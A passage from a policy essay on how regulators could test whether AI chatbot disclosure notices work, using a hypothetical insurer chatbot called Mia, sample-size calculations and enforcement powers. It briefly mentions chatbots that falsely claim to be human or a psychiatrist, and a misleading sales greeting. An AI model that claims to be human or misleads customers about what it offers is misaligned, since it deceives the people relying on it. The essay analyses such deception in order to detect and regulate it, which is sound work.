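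Such a survey of Mia's customers might find that they know they are talking to software but expect it to compare the whole market, and the warning would then address that expectation. Article 50 instead requires the same disclosure for every chatbot, whatever its users believe. But if only 2 in 100 customers took Mia for a person, Ayres and Schwartz's majority rule would drop the identity notice, even though those are the customers it protects.

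EU guidance on data protection law already suggests testing notices but does not require it. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, published the guidance in 2017. Its *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* explain that a privacy notice is "intelligible" if an average member of its audience would understand it. A company that is unsure whether its notice meets this standard can use user panels or readability tests. It must be able to demonstrate that it is transparent, but it may do so in other ways.

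Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers among others, comes closer to a performance standard. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* includes, as good practice, testing whether customers understand a product's limits and testing with vulnerable groups. If a firm finds that its customers don't understand, the FCA's handbook, *The Consumer Duty* (2024), requires it to change the communication. If better wording alone would not be enough, the firm must also change the product or the sales process, where appropriate.

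Firms seem to find such testing hard. The FCA surveyed 38 firms in September 2025 (Financial Institutions News, *FCA sets out good practice for consumer understanding outcome*), and its findings listed weak evidence of testing and weak monitoring among the areas to improve (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA findings on approach to consumer understanding outcome*, 2026). A duty to test probably also needs a stated method and a pass mark.

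### A test for Mia's notice

No authority has published a method for testing AI notices, but the experiments described so far include most of the steps. A regulator could proceed as follows.

1. State the facts that a customer should know after seeing the notice.
2. Record the chat as customers meet it on ordinary phones and computers, including the button that opens it, the photograph and Mia's first replies.
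3. Recruit people who resemble the real users, with enough children and older people to report on separately if they are likely to use the chat.
4. Assign each person at random to the company's version, a version with the regulator's reference notice, or one with no notice.
5. Give everyone the same task, such as finding out whether a policy covers a flooded cellar, and then ask the questions.
6. Apply a rule for passing or failing that the regulator published before collecting any data.

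The second step has to cover the surroundings because the French cookie experiment showed that people respond differently to the same text when the design around it changes. The reference version should therefore leave out Mia's photograph as well as her greeting. Experts in American court cases build their comparison material similarly, by removing only the elements they suspect of misleading people. Willis and colleagues point out that this method will miss any confusing feature left in both versions.

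The group without a notice shows how much people already know, so the regulator can calculate the gain from each notice. That group also provides evidence on whether the exception for obvious AI applies. If a tenth of the people who saw no notice thought Mia was an employee, the insurer could hardly rely on that exception.

An average can hide poor understanding in the groups that the law singles out. If 95% of younger customers understand a notice but only 70% of older ones do, and a fifth of customers are older, the overall figure is 90%. The European Commission requires a notice to be easy for children or people with disabilities to understand when they are part of the foreseeable audience. A regulator checking this needs a separate result for each group.

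### Asking about something people don't already know

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% of the people who saw no notice correctly said whether they were talking to a person or a machine, which is the obvious question for testing an identity notice. If the rule allows a company's notice to score up to five points below the reference, a company that showed no notice would pass.

The allowance should therefore depend on how much the reference notice achieves. If the reference raises correct answers from 70% to 92%, an allowance of five points preserves at least three quarters of the gain. If it raises them from 98% to 99%, the allowance can be only a quarter of a point to preserve the same three quarters. Measuring to that precision would take about 33,000 people in each group.

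Asking people whether they recognized the AI is still useful for phone calls, social media accounts and services that mix human and AI replies, where they may not know. For a typed chat, the regulator learns more by asking people what follows from the fact that they are talking to an AI, or by watching what they do with its answers.

| What the question tests | Example | Informed response |
|---|---|---|
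| Recognition | "Who or what answered your questions?" | Software |
| Consequences | "Did a person check the answers before you saw them?" | No |
| Purpose | "Another insurer sells the same cover for less. Would Mia tell you?" | No |
| Reliance | The customer gets one correct and one wrong answer and can act on each or check it | Acts on the correct one more often than the wrong one |

The wording of the test questions matters too. Open questions leave less room for guessing, but Willis and colleagues note that they can miss things people know but don't think to mention. A multiple-choice question can include "not sure" as an answer so people don't have to guess. The first question has to come before any others that mention AI, because those would give the answer away.

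The Commission's seven-word sentence may not help people answer the questions on consequences or purpose, since it mentions neither. In that case the reference notice would do no better than no notice on those questions, and the regulator couldn't fairly fail the insurer for matching it, because the fault would lie in how little the law requires. But the insurer's version could still do worse than no notice, which a test of recognition alone would not detect. If 40% of people without a notice know that Mia sells only one company's policies, and only 25% know it after reading that Mia will "find the cover that suits you", the greeting has misinformed people.

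### How many people the test needs

The rule for passing can take the form of a non-inferiority test, which puts the burden of proof on the company. The company's notice passes only if the data rule out that it is worse than the reference by more than a stated margin. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who understand either notice, and d is the margin. The two z values depend on how much error the regulator accepts. A 2.5% chance of passing a notice that is worse by the full margin gives z_α = 1.96. A 90% chance of passing a notice that is as good as the reference gives z_β = 1.28. Squaring their sum gives about 10.51. With 90% comprehension and a margin of five points, the calculation is 10.51 × 0.18 / 0.0025, or about 757 people per group and 2,271 across the three groups.

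Suppose 681 of 757 people shown the reference notice answer correctly, and 674 of another 757 shown the insurer's notice do. The insurer's notice scores about one percentage point lower and could plausibly be up to 4.0 points worse, so it passes. If only 666 people answered correctly with the insurer's notice, it would score two points lower, could plausibly be up to 5.1 points worse, and would fail.

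The formula assumes that both notices are equally good. If they aren't, the required sample size changes sharply, because it depends on the distance between the true gap and the margin.

| Understand the reference notice | Understand the company's notice | Margin | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 5 points | 757 |
| 90% | 92% | 5 points | 351 |
| 90% | 88% | 5 points | 2,284 |
| 90% | 90% | 10 points | 190 |
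| 70% | 70% | 5 points | 1,766 |

A company whose notice is slightly better than the regulator's can pass the test with half as many people, while one whose notice is slightly worse needs three times as many. If the company pays for the test, it saves money by writing a clearer notice. The wider margin in the fourth row would make separate samples of children or older people affordable, but a notice that serves those groups noticeably worse could then pass.

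Reliance takes many more people to test. Suppose each person gets one correct and one wrong answer from Mia, and people follow 80% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. To show that the company's notice doesn't shrink this 20-point difference by more than five points, a regulator would need about 3,400 people per group, over four times as many as for the comprehension test. It would need fewer if each person got more answers. A regulator might reserve this test for subjects such as insurance and health, where following a wrong answer does the most harm.

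The published rule needs to specify the questions, the margin and how to treat people who drop out. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, decided before their experiment how large an improvement would have to be to matter. Ayres and Schwartz would also make companies publish a calculation like the one above, showing that their survey was large enough to detect a five-point difference at least 80% of the time.

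### Checking notices in the field

A regulator can't run a trial on every chatbot, so it needs cheaper checks to decide which ones to test. Software like that used by Nouwens and colleagues on cookie banners could open thousands of websites, start a chat on each and record what appears. It could measure whether a notice comes before the first message, how large it is, how strongly it contrasts with the background and whether it stays in view on a small screen. These checks would find missing notices and the faintest ones, but not legible notices that people misunderstand.

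Test calls and chats can show how the system responds when someone asks about it. An inspector might ask Mia whether a real person is available, whether she is human, and whether anyone has checked her advice. One conversation isn't enough, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If Mia claims to be human in 1 of 100 chats, an inspector needs about 300 chats, which software can run overnight, to have a 95% chance of seeing that claim at least once.

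The company's own records may be the most useful evidence. Willis and colleagues note that firms study where customers look, click and move the mouse on their websites. In 2002 an American court decided for itself what counts as conspicuous, partly because it thought relying on evidence would leave companies too unsure how to draft. Willis and colleagues think this reasoning is badly out of date because companies now constantly test and revise what they show customers.

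The inspector would ask for every version of the insurer's notice, the dates each ran, the share of visitors who saw it and the results the insurer recorded. If the plain sentence reduced sales and the grey line didn't, customers may have missed the grey line, or they may have seen it and not minded. The sales figures would therefore justify a comprehension test but couldn't replace one. Internal messages about why the company dropped the plain sentence could show whether it knew customers were missing the grey line.

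Willis and colleagues also suggest surveying actual customers about transactions they have already made. Such a survey covers everything the customers saw, under real conditions. A regulator can't tell from it whether the notice or something else caused a mistake, so it complements the randomised test.

### Powers to run these tests

The Commission's guidelines place Article 50 within the EU's general system for checking products, set out in Regulation 2019/1020 and the AI Act. National market surveillance authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Regulation 2019/1020 lets them demand documents and data, inspect premises without warning, and obtain products under a cover identity. The AI Act lets them carry out some of these checks remotely. So an inspector can pose as a customer to chat with Mia, and can require the insurer to hand over records relevant to whether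 its notice complies.

Neither law appears to give authorities an express power to make a company run a randomised trial of a chatbot notice. An authority would have to run the trial itself on a copy of the chat, or invite the company to submit its own. The results would be evidence either that the notice is "clear and distinguishable" or that people can easily overlook or misunderstand it, but no comprehension score would automatically decide the case. Consumer protection authorities keep their own powers, so they could use the same data.

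In the United States, most state consumer protection laws let the attorney general issue civil investigative demands, which compel a company to produce documents or answer questions before any lawsuit. Investigators can also pose as users, as Pennsylvania's did with the chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist. A survey can then show what impression the company left. Ayres and Schwartz explain that under federal laws on deceptive advertising, a company can be liable for a false impression even if everything it wrote is literally true. In one case they describe, Whirlpool had to defend its advertisements for "steam dryers" against a survey that found 65% of consumers believed the machines used actual steam.

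The companion-chatbot laws require a "clear and conspicuous" notice, a phrase courts have long experience with. According to Willis and colleagues, most courts agree that a disclosure is conspicuous if a reasonable consumer would notice it and clear if a reasonable consumer would understand it. A comprehension test measures both directly. But some judges decide by reading the notice themselves, and others look only at features such as type size, so an attorney general with a good survey can't be sure that a court will use it.

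Regulators also have options short of a fine. James Grimmelmann, reviewing Willis's article on the legal website Jotwell, suggests that regulators could use poor comprehension scores to choose whom to investigate, or treat a failed benchmark as unfair or deceptive in itself. Willis has also proposed that courts order companies caught deceiving people to cut customer confusion to a set level by a deadline, and to pay independent auditors to confirm it. According to the Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud*, her reason is that companies can fully obey detailed orders about their websites and still deceive customers. A settlement over a chatbot could include such a term even where the law sets no comprehension standard.

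### Cost and small companies

The basic test is cheap for a large company. Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour, so 2,271 people would cost about $4,500 for ten minutes each, not counting the panel's fee and the work of building the three versions. Recruiting the insurer's own customers, or children with their parents' consent, would cost more, but the insurer that gains €60,000 a year from its grey line could easily afford it.

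Many companies use the same chat window from the same supplier, so one test could cover all of them if they left the notice and its surroundings unchanged. The FCA's handbook similarly suggests that the firm responsible for producing a message is the more suitable one to test it.

Small companies would struggle to find 757 customers, let alone three groups of them. Ayres and Schwartz would exempt sellers with no more than 500 employees and no more than $20 million in annual retail sales. These sellers would only have to copy warnings that larger rivals' surveys had shown to be necessary. Similarly, a regulator could let small chatbot companies use its notice without testing anything. The FCA expects small firms to test too, but in proportion to their size.

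### Companies that prepare for the test

A company that knows the regulator's questions can write its notice to fit them. This helps customers if, for example, the question is whether Mia would mention a cheaper rival and the insurer responds by writing "Mia won't tell you about cheaper policies elsewhere". It becomes a problem when people can answer by matching words on the screen without understanding them. The regulator can draw its questions from a larger set, vary the wording and describe situations that the notice doesn't mention.

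Companies that write their own survey questions can make customers' mistakes look harmless. Ayres and Schwartz describe a social network that asks users whether they have let it use their photographs, instead of whether it may sell pictures of their friends for funeral home advertisements. Most users might correctly answer yes to the first question and be shocked by the second. Ayres and Schwartz would let rival companies, consumer groups and academics submit surveys with more pointed questions. A rival insurer would have good reason to ask what Mia's customers believe about prices elsewhere.

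A company might also show inspectors a better notice than customers get. Volkswagen did something similar by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only then. A website can recognise a regulator's network address much more easily. Regulators can make this harder by checking from ordinary phones and home connections, and by using cover identities. Comparing the notices they see with the company's own records of what it showed would expose the difference in treatment.

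Different customers may see different notices even if nobody is cheating. If the insurer shows its plain sentence to a tenth of visitors and the grey line to the rest, and 92% of the first group and 73% of the second know that Mia is software, then 75% of all visitors know. An inspector who happened to see the plain sentence would overestimate that share. Personalised messages make this worse, and Willis and colleagues conclude that regulators will increasingly have to measure what a firm's actual customers understand, because nobody can test every version.

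### Who decides how many may misunderstand

American courts tend to find an advertisement deceptive when about 10% of the relevant consumers misunderstand it, Willis and colleagues report. The courts haven't explained this figure. In survey experiments, it is the difference in misunderstanding between people who saw the real advertisement and people who saw a corrected one. Willis and colleagues suspect that it roughly reflects the margin of error in a typical experiment with 200 people per group. If so, it is the smallest effect such surveys could detect rather than a judgement about how much confusion is acceptable.

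They discuss several better ways to limit how many customers a notice may confuse. A regulator could weigh costs against benefits, which is sound in theory but probably impossible to calculate. It could require every company to match the best in the market, though that achieves little where all of them confuse their customers. Or it could start with a generous cap, perhaps allowing 50% of customers to be confused, and tighten it over time. Comparing a company's notice with a tested reference notice suits identity notices best, since the company has to do only as well as the regulator already has.

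Someone still has to choose the margin, which is as much a political decision as a statistical one. At 100,000 chats a year, a margin of five points could leave 5,000 more people uninformed than the reference notice would. The Commission could recommend a non-binding margin in its guidelines, but a binding one for chatbot notices would need a change in the law, because the Commission's power to impose common rules covers only marks and labels. Publishing the proposed margin for comment first would at least let consumer groups argue publicly with the industry about it.

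### People who are paid to pay attention

Paid participants know that questions are coming, so they read more carefully than a customer dealing with a flooded cellar. Willis and colleagues cite a mortgage experiment in which a new form improved people's understanding in a quiet room, but the improvement vanished when the experimenter made small talk. Willis also predicted that firms would "run circles around" well-tested disclosures "when studies end and marketing begins", as quoted in the Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Lauren Willis Article on the CFPB and Consumer Comprehension*. In a 2015 post for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, she therefore called for independent tests on random samples of real customers.

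Participants who read more carefully than ordinary customers make the weaker notice look better, because they find the grey line that customers miss. Careless answers usually make it harder for researchers to prove their point, but in a non-inferiority test they also help the company with the weaker notice. If half of the participants clicked at random, the nine-point gap between the insurer's plain sentence and Mia's greeting would shrink to 4.5 points, and the greeting would pass a large enough test.

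The regulator can counter this by hiding the study's purpose, as the French researchers did, and by giving people an absorbing task on their own phones. It shouldn't exclude people for missing the notice, since that is part of what the test measures, but it can exclude those who fail checks unrelated to the notice. It should also publish in advance that the test is void unless the reference notice clearly beats no notice, because if participants are too careless for that difference to appear, the test can't establish whether the insurer's notice is good enough.
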